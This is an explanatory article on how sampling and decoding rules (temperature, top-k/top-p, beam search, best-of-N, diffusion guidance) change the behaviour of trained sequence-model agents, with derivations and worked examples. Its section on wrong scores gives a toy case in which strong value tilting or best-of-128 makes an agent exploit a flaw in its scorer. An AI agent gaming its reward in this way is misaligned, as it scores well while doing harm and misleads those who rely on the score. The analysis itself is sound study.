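# How sampling and decoding choices change the behaviour of sequence-model agents

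## Sequence-model agents and the step between prediction and action

A sequence-model agent is a program that acts, for example by playing a game or moving a robot, using a neural network trained to predict trajectories. A trajectory records what the agent observed, what it did and what reward (a number that scores the result) it received at each step of one run. The approach belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act in ways that earn reward. It took hold in 2021, when two teams working at the same time treated reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, similar to how a language model predicts the next word of a text.

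The network in a sequence-model agent outputs a prediction, usually as probabilities, and separate code called the decoder turns that prediction into an action. The decoder has its own settings, some of them familiar from chatbots, such as temperature. Two agents with the same network weights can therefore behave differently if their decoder settings differ.

### From a trajectory to a sequence

A four-step game with rewards 0, 1, 0 and 2 has a return, or total reward, of 3. The return-to-go at each step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, which gives 3, 3, 2 and 2. Anyone with a recording of the game can calculate these numbers afterwards and write them beside each step.

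The Decision Transformer, introduced by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), uses this trick. It represents each step as a return-to-go (the reward still to be won), a state and an action, and the network learns to predict the action from everything before it. The return-to-go is known for a recorded game but not during live play, so the user supplies a target instead. The published code sets the target at 90 points in the Atari game Breakout and 20 in Pong, then subtracts the reward earned after every step so that the network always receives the amount remaining. Because the network has learned which actions tend to go with high returns and which with low ones, the target selects between them, a method called return conditioning.

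The other 2021 system, the Trajectory Transformer, predicts the whole record and not only the actions. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, worked mostly with simulated robots, whose states and actions are lists of continuous numbers. They cut the range of each number into 100 bins and treated each bin as a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. (The bins either have equal width or hold equal shares of the training data.) A robot with 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers then takes up 16 tokens per time step, once reward and return-to-go have a token each. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

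$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the i-th token of the trajectory τ and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that plays 41 Atari games from screen images. Each screen is divided into 36 patches, followed by a return, an action and a reward, which makes 39 tokens per frame, or 156 for the four frames the network receives at once. The return comes after the observation instead of before it, so the network can predict a plausible return from what is on the screen.

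This kind of training produces a model that assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the next token is an action, these probabilities form the base distribution, which is the model's distribution over actions before a decoder changes it. The training objective covers how to predict actions, but not how to choose one from the prediction. Suppose the players in the recordings went left 60% of the time in some situation and right 40% of the time. The best possible prediction is then 60% left and 40% right, and the decoder has to choose a direction.

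On tasks with continuous controls, the original Decision Transformer gave a single action, so there were no probabilities for a temperature setting to adjust. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) recounts that later researchers replaced this deterministic policy with a stochastic one so that the agent could explore.

### Plans that begin as noise

A second family of agents does not write the future one token at a time. Diffuser, from Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, represents a plan as a table with one column per time step, each column holding a state and an action. To train it, the researchers took tables from recorded trajectories, added random noise in varying amounts, and had the network learn to predict the noise. To act, the program runs this process in reverse:

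1. Fill the whole table with random numbers.
2. Ask the network for a slightly cleaner version of the table, and add a small dose of fresh noise to it.
3. Overwrite the first state in the table with the state the robot is really in.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the noise is gone and a plan remains.
5. Execute the plan's first action, observe the result, and start again from random numbers.

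The last step is receding-horizon control, in which the agent plans far ahead, carries out only the first part of the plan, and then plans again. The model generates all columns of the table together, so a goal at the end of the table can influence the action at the beginning.

Decision Diffuser, introduced in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022), denoises only the states. A second network then infers which action would take the robot from its current state to the next one in the plan. Ajay and colleagues separated the two because they judged actions, which are often discrete or jerky sequences of motor torques, harder to model than states.

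This family also includes many current robot policies known as vision-language-action models (VLAs). They take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. A common way to produce the chunk is flow matching, in which a network gradually transforms random noise into a chunk. The usual sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the chunk for a given input. In an experiment in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), one policy succeeded at a task with some samples of starting noise and failed with others.

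Denoising models also have a base distribution, but they don't provide it as a list of probabilities, so researchers can only sample plans from it and examine them.

### Conditioning and the decoder

Conditioning is whatever the user or the surrounding system supplies to select a behaviour. The Decision Transformer takes a target return, and the Trajectory Transformer can take a goal state, placed at the front of the sequence. Conditioning can also be a prompt in plain English. The chess model in *CHSM8* (2026) accepts style instructions, including one to attack the king at all costs.

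The decoder is the rule, including its settings, that turns the model's predicted distribution into an executed action. It can be varied separately from the prompt. In CHSM8's tests of playing strength, the prompt can change between matches, but the decoder stays the same and selects the highest-scoring legal move, without sampling or search. One could also keep the prompt fixed and sample moves instead. Ajay and colleagues' algorithm for Decision Diffuser makes the same separation by taking the condition and the strength of guidance towards it as two inputs. Janner (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, describes the general method as fitting a model that predicts the future, then using it to compare candidate action sequences and select the one with the best predicted result.

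The line between conditioning and decoding is not always this clear. In the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, the program samples a target return from the network's own predictions, with a bias towards high values, rather than taking one from a user. The network then conditions its action on that return. But because a rule applied to the model's output produces the return, it makes more sense to count that rule as part of the decoder. Lee and colleagues say the procedure affects only inference, not training.

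### The common decoders

Suppose a token-by-token model drives a small robot and, at a junction, assigns probabilities of 50% to forward, 30% to left, 15% to right and 5% to reverse. The simplest decoder samples from these probabilities directly, while the others change them first.

Greedy choice takes the likeliest action every time. Here the robot always goes forward, and the other three numbers might as well not exist.

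Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely option, approaching greedy choice as T approaches zero, while values above 1 flatten the distribution. Temperature can change within a run. For example, chess programs in the style of AlphaZero sample their opening moves when playing against themselves, then switch to greedy play (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026).

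Truncation removes unlikely actions and redistributes their probability among the rest. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely actions. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked actions whose probabilities reach a given total, so it keeps fewer actions when the model assigns most of the probability to a few.

| Decoder | Forward | Left | Right | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
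| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| T = 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| T = 2 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most if reversing is dangerous. If the robot meets the same odds 100 times in a row, the chance that it reverses at least once is more than 99% under plain sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes reversing rarer, but the chance is still about one half. Truncation can remove a rare action entirely, and with either kind in the table the chance of reversing is zero.

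The order in which a program applies temperature and truncation can also change which actions remain available. Chen and colleagues' code divides the network's raw scores by the temperature, applies top-k, and then converts the scores to probabilities. Top-k would keep the same actions in either order, because temperature never changes their ranking. Top-p can keep different ones, because it depends on their probabilities, which temperature does change. At T = 2, the three most likely actions add up to only 88%, so a top-p rule of 0.9 applied after the temperature also keeps reverse, at 12%. Applying top-p first would have removed reverse.

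Beam search compares sequences of tokens instead of choosing each token separately. At each step, it extends a fixed number of partial sequences with every possible next token, scores the results and keeps the same number of the best. The score can be probability, as in translation software, or predicted reward, which the Trajectory Transformer uses to find sequences with high returns.

In best-of-N selection, the program draws N complete candidates from the model, scores each with some measure of quality, and executes the highest-scoring one. The agent's action therefore depends on the scoring measure as well as the model.

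Denoising models can be steered with guidance, which pushes the partly denoised plan towards a condition at every denoising step. A guidance weight, w, sets the strength of the push. Diffuser gets the direction from a second network that predicts return. Decision Diffuser runs one network twice, with and without the condition, and adds w times the difference to the unconditional prediction. A weight of 0 therefore ignores the condition, 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and higher values move the prediction further in the same direction.

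Denoising models also have settings with no equivalent in text generation, including the starting noise, the number of denoising passes and the number of actions to execute before planning again.

### A choice that hides in defaults

The decoder can change an agent's behaviour a good deal even when the weights and conditioning are fixed. *Fewer Steps, Better Actions* (2026) reports tests of SmolVLA, a compact robot policy, in which the weights were frozen and only the number of denoising steps varied. The policy succeeded in 35.0% of episodes with one step, 60.8% with two, and 64.4% with ten. Each figure rests on 500 episodes, so chance could explain the gap between two steps and ten, but not the gap between one and two.

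The decoder rarely gets much attention, partly because it is set through function arguments. In the Decision Transformer's code, the function that picks an action is greedy by default, but the Atari evaluation overrides that default and samples at temperature 1. Someone who loaded the same weights and used the defaults would run a different agent from the one Chen and colleagues evaluated, and would see no error message.

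Papers often report decoding settings only in an appendix. Examples include the Trajectory Transformer's beam width of 256 and planning horizon of 15 steps, and the rule in *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) that Atari actions come only from the top 85th percentile of the network's scores. Later users change such settings for speed. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) cut SmolVLA's denoising steps from ten to two and had it execute ten actions per chunk, where its developers had replanned after every action. The paper discloses these changes and reports that using fewer denoising steps lowered performance only slightly on one benchmark and improved it on another, but the "SmolVLA" in its results still differs slightly from the agent its developers tested. The decoder can also change between training and testing. In *JKO-GRPO* (2026), the robot policy gathers its training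 experience with a partly random sampler and is evaluated with a deterministic one.

According to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, the defaults for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9, are in a configuration file that accompanies the model. Documentation can be wrong about defaults. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters module*, for example, gives the default for top-k as 50 in one line and as 1 a few lines further down.

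Several kinds of evidence bear on how much sampling and decoding choices matter, and some are stronger than others. Mathematical derivations give the exact effect of a decoding rule on a known distribution, but they can't determine what distribution a trained network has learned. Papers that run one trained model under several decoders show that behaviour can change without retraining, although they often change several settings at once. Controlled sweeps, which vary one setting and hold the others fixed, give the most direct evidence for the tasks they cover. A large comparison of diffusion planners allows the effects of decoder settings to be compared with those of architecture and training choices. Trials on physical robots test whether an effect holds outside simulation, usually with far fewer runs.

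## What the mathematics says a decoding rule does to behaviour

A decoder moves probability between the options in the base distribution. Temperature, truncation and ordinary beam search do this using only the model's own probabilities. They usually produce likelihood sharpening, which makes likely options more likely and unlikely ones less likely, though a temperature above 1 does the reverse. Guidance, best-of-N selection, return tilting and reward-scored search also use an estimate of how good each option is. They apply a value tilt, which can raise the probability of an unlikely option if its estimate is high enough.

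### Sharpening by likelihood

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive greedy choice, temperature and truncation from a single optimisation problem. Let p be the base distribution over options a. At each step the decoder chooses a new distribution q that maximises

$$\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + T\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_a q(a)\log q(a).$$

The first term grows as q favours options that are likely under the model. The second contains the entropy H, a measure of randomness that is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. If T is zero, only the first term counts, and the best q puts everything on the likeliest option, which is greedy choice. If T is positive, the solution is

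$$q(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}},$$

which is sampling at temperature T. Top-k and top-p solve the same problem with the added constraint that certain options get zero probability. The reward for the task appears nowhere in the problem, so it can't affect the answer.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) collects results on how temperature affects a single choice. Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy, unless all the options are equally likely. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the model's original distribution, provided that the model has a single most likely option and gives every option some probability.

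"Closest" here refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when q and p are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For example, if p is a fair coin and q is a coin that always lands heads, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

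Small changes in temperature can have large effects over a long run. Suppose that at temperature 1 an agent chooses a normal action with probability 98% and a harmful one with probability 2% at every step. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the harmful action's probability falls to 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.9604), or about 0.04%. If its probability at each step is h, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − h)^100, which is about 87% at temperature 1 and about 4% at temperature 0.5.

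| Decoder | Harmful action, per step | At least once in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 12.5% | over 99.9% |
| T = 1 | 2% | 87% |
| T = 0.5 | 0.04% | 4% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

The calculation assumes the same odds at every step, which a real run won't have. But the odds compound even when they vary, so a decoding setting that seems to affect only style can determine whether an agent usually or seldom does harm.

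Low temperatures are not necessarily safe. Suppose instead that the agent is stuck and only the 2% action can free it. Sampling at T = 1 takes 50 steps on average to free it, and sampling at T = 0.5 takes about 2,400. Under greedy choice, the agent stays stuck forever. If the harmful action had a probability of 60% rather than 2%, greedy choice would make it certain. Likelihood sharpening makes an agent more typical of what its model learned to predict, so it helps only if typical behaviour was good.

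### Tempering a step and tempering a trajectory

The most likely first action doesn't always begin the most likely trajectory. Suppose action A has probability 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely continuations, while action B has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Each complete trajectory through A then has probability 0.06, and the one through B has 0.4.

Greedy choice takes A. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both actions after the first step. Extending them gives ten sequences with probability 0.06 each and one with probability 0.4, so the search ranks B first. With a width of 1, it would have discarded B at the first step and chosen A, as greedy choice does.

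Temperature has the same ambiguity. One can temper each step separately, as nearly all software does, or temper the probabilities of complete trajectories. At T = 0.5 the two move the agent in opposite directions:

| Decoder | Takes A | Takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% | 40% |
| T = 0.5 at each step | 69% | 31% |
| T = 0.5 on whole trajectories | 18% | 82% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 |
| Beam search, width 2 | 0 | 100% |

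In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) trace the difference to the order of two operations. Tempering by steps adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow an action, then raises the total to a power. With a power of 2, this gives (10 × 0.06)² = 0.36 for A and 0.4² = 0.16 for B. Tempering whole trajectories raises each trajectory's probability to the power before adding, which gives 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for A and still 0.16 for B. Compared with tempering whole trajectories, tempering by steps therefore favours actions with many individually unlikely futures over actions with one very likely future.

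A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the same point in terms of rescaling. Write α for 1/T. Tempering by steps gives a trajectory x the probability

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})}, \qquad Z_t(x_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the part of the trajectory before token t, and v runs over the possible next tokens. Tempering whole trajectories divides by one constant instead. The two agree only if the product of the Z's is the same for every trajectory. In the example, Z at the second step is 1 after B but only 0.1 after A, since ten options at 10% each, squared, add up to 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies A's share by ten.

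Programs apply temperature one step at a time because they can't feasibly compute the single normalising constant needed to temper whole trajectories. That constant is a sum over every possible trajectory, and for the simulated robot with 16 tokens per time step and 100 values per token, even one time step has 10^32 possibilities. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the step-by-step method myopic and train models to approximate whole-trajectory tempering. Karan and Du approximate it without training, by repeatedly regenerating the end of a sequence and accepting or rejecting the new version according to its probability. On maths, coding and science questions, this brought ordinary language models close to versions trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes past them. Favouring a model's most likely complete answers can therefore improve results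 without a reward, as long as those answers tend to be right.

That condition is less safe for an agent than it seems. In the example, B need not be a better action than A. A's ten continuations could be slightly different ways around an obstacle, and B could be standing still. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the action space. If wider bins merged A's ten continuations into one token, the trajectory through A would have probability 0.6 and beam search would choose it. A trajectory also contains observations, so a search for likely or high-scoring trajectories can favour lucky events that the agent doesn't control.

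When temperature is applied step by step, lowering it can also make the whole sequence more random. Mattei and Loureiro give an example that amounts to an agent choosing between two corridors, with probabilities of 51% and 49%. The first ends in a junction where the agent turns one way or the other with probabilities of 51% and 49%, while in the second it does the same thing 99% of the time. The entropy of the complete route falls from 1.07 nats at T = 1 to 1.05 at T = 0.5, then rises to 1.08 at T = 0.1. Cooling sends the agent more often into the first corridor, where its next move is close to a coin flip. The route becomes predictable only at still lower temperatures.

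### Tilting by value

A value tilt multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that depends on how good the action is. The usual measure in reinforcement learning is the advantage, A(s, a). This is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its base policy, minus the return it can expect if it follows the base policy from the start. (The base policy is what results from sampling the base distribution unchanged.) Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, study policies of the form

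$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; f(A(s,a))^w\;\hat\pi(a \mid s),$$

which they call product policies. Here $\hat\pi$ is the base policy, f is a function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, and w ≥ 0 sets the strength of the tilt. The sign ∝ means that one still has to rescale the right-hand side to add up to 1.

The stuck agent from earlier has a 2% probability of taking the action that frees it. If freedom is worth 10 points more than staying put and f(A) = e^A, then at w = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the odds of that action by e^5, or about 148, which raises its probability to 75%. Changing the temperature could not do this, because temperature can't raise the less likely of two options above 50%.

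The base policy still matters, because an action with zero base probability stays at zero however good it is. If f is strictly increasing, then as w grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best actions among those with nonzero base probability. Reward-scored beam search approximates this extreme. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer applies a milder tilt to its predicted returns before it chooses an action.

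Frans and colleagues prove that a product policy never has a lower expected return than the base policy. The proof starts with a single state. Write Q for the expected return of an action, which is the advantage plus a constant. For any two actions, the one with the higher Q has at least as large a weight f, so the difference in Q times the difference in f is never negative. Averaging over all pairs of actions gives

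$$\mathbb{E}[Q f] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q]\;\mathbb{E}[f],$$

and dividing by E[f] shows that the reweighted average of Q is at least as high as the original one. To get from one state to a whole run, Frans and colleagues use a standard result called the policy improvement theorem. If using the new policy for one step and then going back to the old one is never a loss, in any state, then using the new policy throughout isn't a loss either.

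The proof assumes that f is bounded, that the advantages are the base policy's true advantages given everything relevant about the current state, and that the program samples exactly from the product. Frans and colleagues describe true advantages and exact sampling as idealisations. The guarantee is also weak because the improvement may be zero.

The theorem compares each tilted policy with the base policy, not with other tilted policies. This matters more to anyone adjusting w, because a strong tilt can be worse than a moderate one even if every advantage is exact. Suppose an agent can take 1 point immediately or go through a door to two buttons, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing. The base policy goes through the door half the time and then presses the 10-point button only 5% of the time. Going through the door is therefore worth 0.5 points on average, less than the sure point,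 and the base policy's expected return is 0.75.

With the tilt f(A) = e^A and w = 1, the agent presses the right button more than 99.9% of the time and still goes through the door 38% of the time, for an expected return of 4.39. At w = 10 it almost always takes the sure point, and the expected return drops to 1.06, which is still above 0.75, as the theorem requires. The return drops because the advantages were calculated for an agent that is bad with the buttons, and the tilted agent no longer is. So an inaccurate model is only one possible explanation when performance falls at a high guidance weight.

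### The price of leaving the base policy

The exponential tilt, with f(A) = e^A, also solves a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, which is to earn as much as possible while staying close to the base policy. Let β be the price of each nat of divergence, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The solution is $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$, a product policy with w = 1/β. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a proof that comes down to one identity. For any policy π,

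$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where Z is the constant that rescales π\*. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the left side is largest when the divergence on the right is zero, and that happens only when π equals π\*.

The formula is exact for a single decision. For a whole run, it holds if one weights states by how often the base policy visits them, but that weighting becomes less accurate as the behaviour changes. With that reservation, raising w from 1 to 3 at run time cuts the penalty for departing from the learned behaviour to a third, without retraining.

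### Guidance as a tilt

In denoising models, guidance applies a value tilt by way of Bayes' rule. Suppose the training data carry a label o that marks good actions. How strongly an action suggests the label is proportional to how much likelier the action becomes once the model receives the label as a condition. The guided policy is then

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \hat\pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\hat\pi(a \mid s, o)}{\hat\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{w}.$$

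Weights above 1 shift the probabilities further than ordinary conditioning does. If one of two actions has a probability of 10% without the label and 30% with it, then w = 2 raises it to 62% and w = 3 to 86%, both higher than either of the model's predictions for that action.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, with β as the exponent, in a policy for robots that fold laundry and make espresso. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) derives the equivalent for models that denoise discrete tokens, so the idea also applies beyond continuous movements.

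When w is above 1, a real sampler only approximates the formula because it applies the exponent separately at each noise level. A noisy plan represents an average over many clean ones, and raising an average to a power gives a different result from averaging the powers. Tempering each step differs from tempering whole trajectories for the same reason.

### Best-of-N as a tilt

Best-of-N selection has no exponent in its settings, but it has one in its mathematics. Let F(a) be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than candidate a. If ties are impossible, a given candidate wins only when the other N − 1 all score lower, and the chance of that is F(a)^(N−1). Any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the base probability by

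$$N\,F(a)^{N-1}.$$

As Choi and colleagues point out, this is a tilt on rank, not on score. A candidate therefore gets the same weight whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin. In the notation of product policies, f is F and w is N − 1. With N = 10, a candidate at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely as before, and one at the median becomes 50 times less likely. No candidate's probability is multiplied by more than N, so a plan with a base probability of one in a million has at most a one in ten thousand chance of execution at N = 100.

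If the score is the true advantage, the improvement theorem also applies to best-of-N. However, best-of-N doesn't always achieve the highest reward possible for its KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a three-outcome example in which best-of-N stays well below that maximum until N reaches about 50. The paper's softened version picks one of the N candidates at random, favouring higher scores, and gets closer to the maximum.

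How far does best-of-N take an agent from its base policy? Many papers gave the KL divergence as

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 0.19 nats for N = 2, 1.20 for N = 8 and about 3.9 for N = 128. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that this is an upper bound and not the exact value. In their simplest example there are two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. However large N gets, selection can do no more than make the better outcome certain, which costs 0.69 nats.

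The bound is close to the true value when repeated candidates are rare. It should therefore be fairly accurate for best-of-N over long continuous plans, but greatly overstate the change for an agent that chooses among a few buttons.

How far best-of-N selection can move an agent from its base policy depends on how often the program selects, as well as on N. Divergences add up over a run, so best-of-2 at each of 100 steps can move the agent up to 19.3 nats, while a single choice among 128 complete plans moves it at most 3.9, despite the much larger N.

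### When the score is wrong

An exponential tilt favours actions with high values of whatever score the designer supplies. Choi and colleagues show that, as the tilt gets stronger, expected true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score under the already tilted distribution. A score that is a good guide to ordinary actions can therefore be a bad one among the top-scoring actions that a strong tilt selects.

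Suppose an agent does nothing useful 70% of the time, for a score and true value of 0. It does its task properly 29% of the time, for a score and true value of 1. It exploits a flaw in the scorer the remaining 1% of the time, for a score of 2 and a true value of −5. Plain sampling has an average true value of 0.24. An exponential tilt, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(w × score) and renormalises, raises that average to 0.28 at w = 0.5 but lowers it to −0.17 at w = 2. Best-of-128 would exploit the flaw 72% of the time. Greedy choice would always take the most likely action, which is to do nothing useful, so it would never exploit the flaw or do the task.

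These examples have exact answers because their probabilities and scores are invented. Nobody has the corresponding numbers for a trained network, and the size of an effect depends heavily on them. If the harmful action in the earlier example had a probability of 0.002% per step instead of 2%, it would occur in about 0.2% of 100-step runs at T = 1, and lowering the temperature would have little benefit. The probabilities that matter most here are those of rare actions, for which training data are scarcest.

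Trained models match the formulas only loosely where researchers have compared the two. Choi and colleagues trained a language model to score higher on a proxy and got about half the improvement that the ideal tilt predicts for the same KL divergence. Frans and colleagues ran some of their experiments with an f that equals 1 for actions with an advantage of zero or more and 0 for all others. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power w leaves it unchanged, so in theory w should have had no effect. Performance changed with w anyway, so the trained networks were not sampling from the distribution in the formula.

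## One trained model, three controllers: beam search in the Trajectory Transformer

The Trajectory Transformer was an early and clear demonstration that the decoder can determine what kind of behaviour an agent shows, as well as how random it is. In 2021, Janner and colleagues built three controllers from one type of network and one search procedure. Selecting likely trajectories, which is likelihood sharpening, makes the agent imitate the recordings it learned from. Putting a goal state first in the sequence makes the agent travel to that goal. Selecting trajectories with high predicted reward, which is a strong value tilt, makes the agent seek reward.

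### Imitation, goals and reward

For imitation, the program runs the same beam search as translation software. Starting from the current state, it tries all 100 possible next tokens at each step and keeps the 256 partial sequences with the highest total log-probability. *Beam Search Description*, a supplement to the paper, notes that every possible first token survives because 256 is more than 100. With the second token there are 10,000 combinations, and from then on the search discards most candidates. Once the sequence is long enough, the program executes the first action in it, observes the new state and searches again.

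The length of the sequence changes what the agent imitates. If the sequence ends after one action, the method is behaviour cloning, and the agent copies what the recorded player would most likely have done next. With a longer sequence, the agent follows the most likely series of actions as a whole, which can begin with a different action from the one behaviour cloning would choose.

Goal-reaching uses the same search but conditions the network on a goal state, placed at the front of the sequence so that it can influence every later prediction. The network has to be trained on sequences in that order. Janner and colleagues tried this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms and doors, with a network that also received an image of the map. The agent reached 94% of its goals on maps not in its training data, without any reward.

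Reward-seeking needs larger changes to the search. The network predicts a reward only once per time step, which is once every 16 tokens for the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, so the search can't score each token by reward. Instead, it builds whole transitions (a state, an action, a reward and a return-to-go) from likely tokens, then treats each transition as a single unit and compares sequences of transitions by reward.

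*trajectory transformer* (2021), the code that Janner and colleagues released, implements the search as follows:

1. Make 128 copies of the recent history and the current state.
2. Duplicate each copy, and sample an action for each of the resulting 256 candidates.
3. Have the network predict the reward for that action and the return that will follow it.
4. Score each candidate by its predicted rewards so far plus the predicted return after them.
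5. Keep the 128 candidates with the highest scores, and have the network fill in the next state for each.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the plans are 15 steps long.
7. Execute the first action of the best plan, observe what really happens, and start again.

After t + 1 steps of planning, the score in step 4 is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^{k}\,\hat r_k + \gamma^{t+1}\,\hat V_t,$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step k of the plan, $\hat V_t$ is the predicted return after step t, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The probability of the plan doesn't appear in the score. The network's probabilities matter elsewhere: they decide which actions become candidates in step 2 and which next state the plan assumes in step 5.

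Without the term $\hat V_t$, the search would be short-sighted and would rate highly a plan that gained a little speed but left the robot about to fall at step 16. But the network learned $\hat V$ from recordings, so $\hat V$ estimates the reward the recorded players went on to collect, not what this planner would collect from the same position. Janner and colleagues accept the mismatch because the estimate only guides the search, though they note that a value function for an improved policy would guide it better.

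### What the settings do

The paper and the released code use somewhat different settings for the reward search. According to the repository, the differences come from a later change in how the program divides numbers into bins.

| Setting | Paper | Code default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width | 256 | 128 | How many partial plans survive each step |
| Planning horizon | 15 steps | 15 steps (5 or 20 on some tasks) | How far ahead the search looks |
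| Context | 5 steps | 5 steps | How much of the sequence the network receives |
| Action tokens | 20 likeliest of 100 | Likeliest tokens holding about 40% of the probability | How far an action may depart from typical behaviour |
| Observation tokens | Likeliest only | Likeliest only | Which future the plan assumes |

The action cutoff limits how far the search can tilt toward high-value actions. An action for Hopper consists of three numbers, so keeping 20 of 100 tokens for each leaves 8,000 of a million possible actions, or 0.8%. The code's cutoff of 0.6 is equivalent to a top-p of 0.4 rather than 0.6, because the code removes the least likely tokens until they hold just under 60% of the probability.

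The context setting limits the network's input to five steps, including steps it has predicted. From the sixth step of a plan onwards, the input no longer includes the robot's real state, so the network is extending its own predictions.

Users have a strong reason to reduce the beam width and horizon, because planning is slow. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Trajectory Transformer took 1.5 seconds to choose one action for Hopper and 32 seconds for a simulated robot hand. Janner and colleagues say that in many environments, smaller values don't hurt performance. According to comments in their code, a smaller search is safe for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d are more sensitive.

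### What the three controllers achieved

Janner and colleagues tested the reward search on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for reinforcement learning. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert policy. Across nine datasets of running, hopping and walking, the search averaged 78.9, with 15 runs per dataset (three for each of five separately trained networks). Behaviour cloning averaged 47.7 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. The best older method, conservative Q-learning, averaged 77.6, which is too close to 78.9 to rank the two confidently.

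The 78.9 average comes from the version whose bins each hold an equal share of the training data. With bins of equal width, the average was 72.6, and almost all of the difference came from one HalfCheetah dataset, where the score fell from 95.0 to 40.8. Equal-width bins were too coarse there to reproduce the precise movements required. Changing the bins requires retraining the model, so this gap does not measure the effect of decoding.

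For imitation, Janner and colleagues trained networks on recordings of expert policies and searched by likelihood. The agents reached 104% of the expert score on Hopper and 109% on Walker2d, again over 15 runs. Comparing these numbers with 78.9 doesn't show that imitation works better than seeking reward, because the imitators learned from experts, while the reward-seekers learned from recordings of mostly mediocre play.

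The reward search also needs a usable score. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and receives a reward only when it reaches the target. Most recorded runs never reach it, so the returns in the data contain little information about which way to go. Janner and colleagues replaced the network's return estimate with a Q-function from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which separately estimates each action's expected return. IQL can combine parts of different runs into a route that no single run contains.

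With this score, the search averaged 84.0 across five AntMaze datasets. IQL, which supplied the Q-function, averaged 63.2 with its own trained policy, and the Decision Transformer averaged 11.8. Janner and colleagues suggest that planning with a Q-function is less sensitive to its errors than training a policy from it. However, the search also used the Trajectory Transformer's network to propose actions, so the decoder wasn't the only difference from IQL. The results for the largest mazes are imprecise, since scores of 66.7 and 60.0 correspond to 10 and 9 successes in 15 runs.

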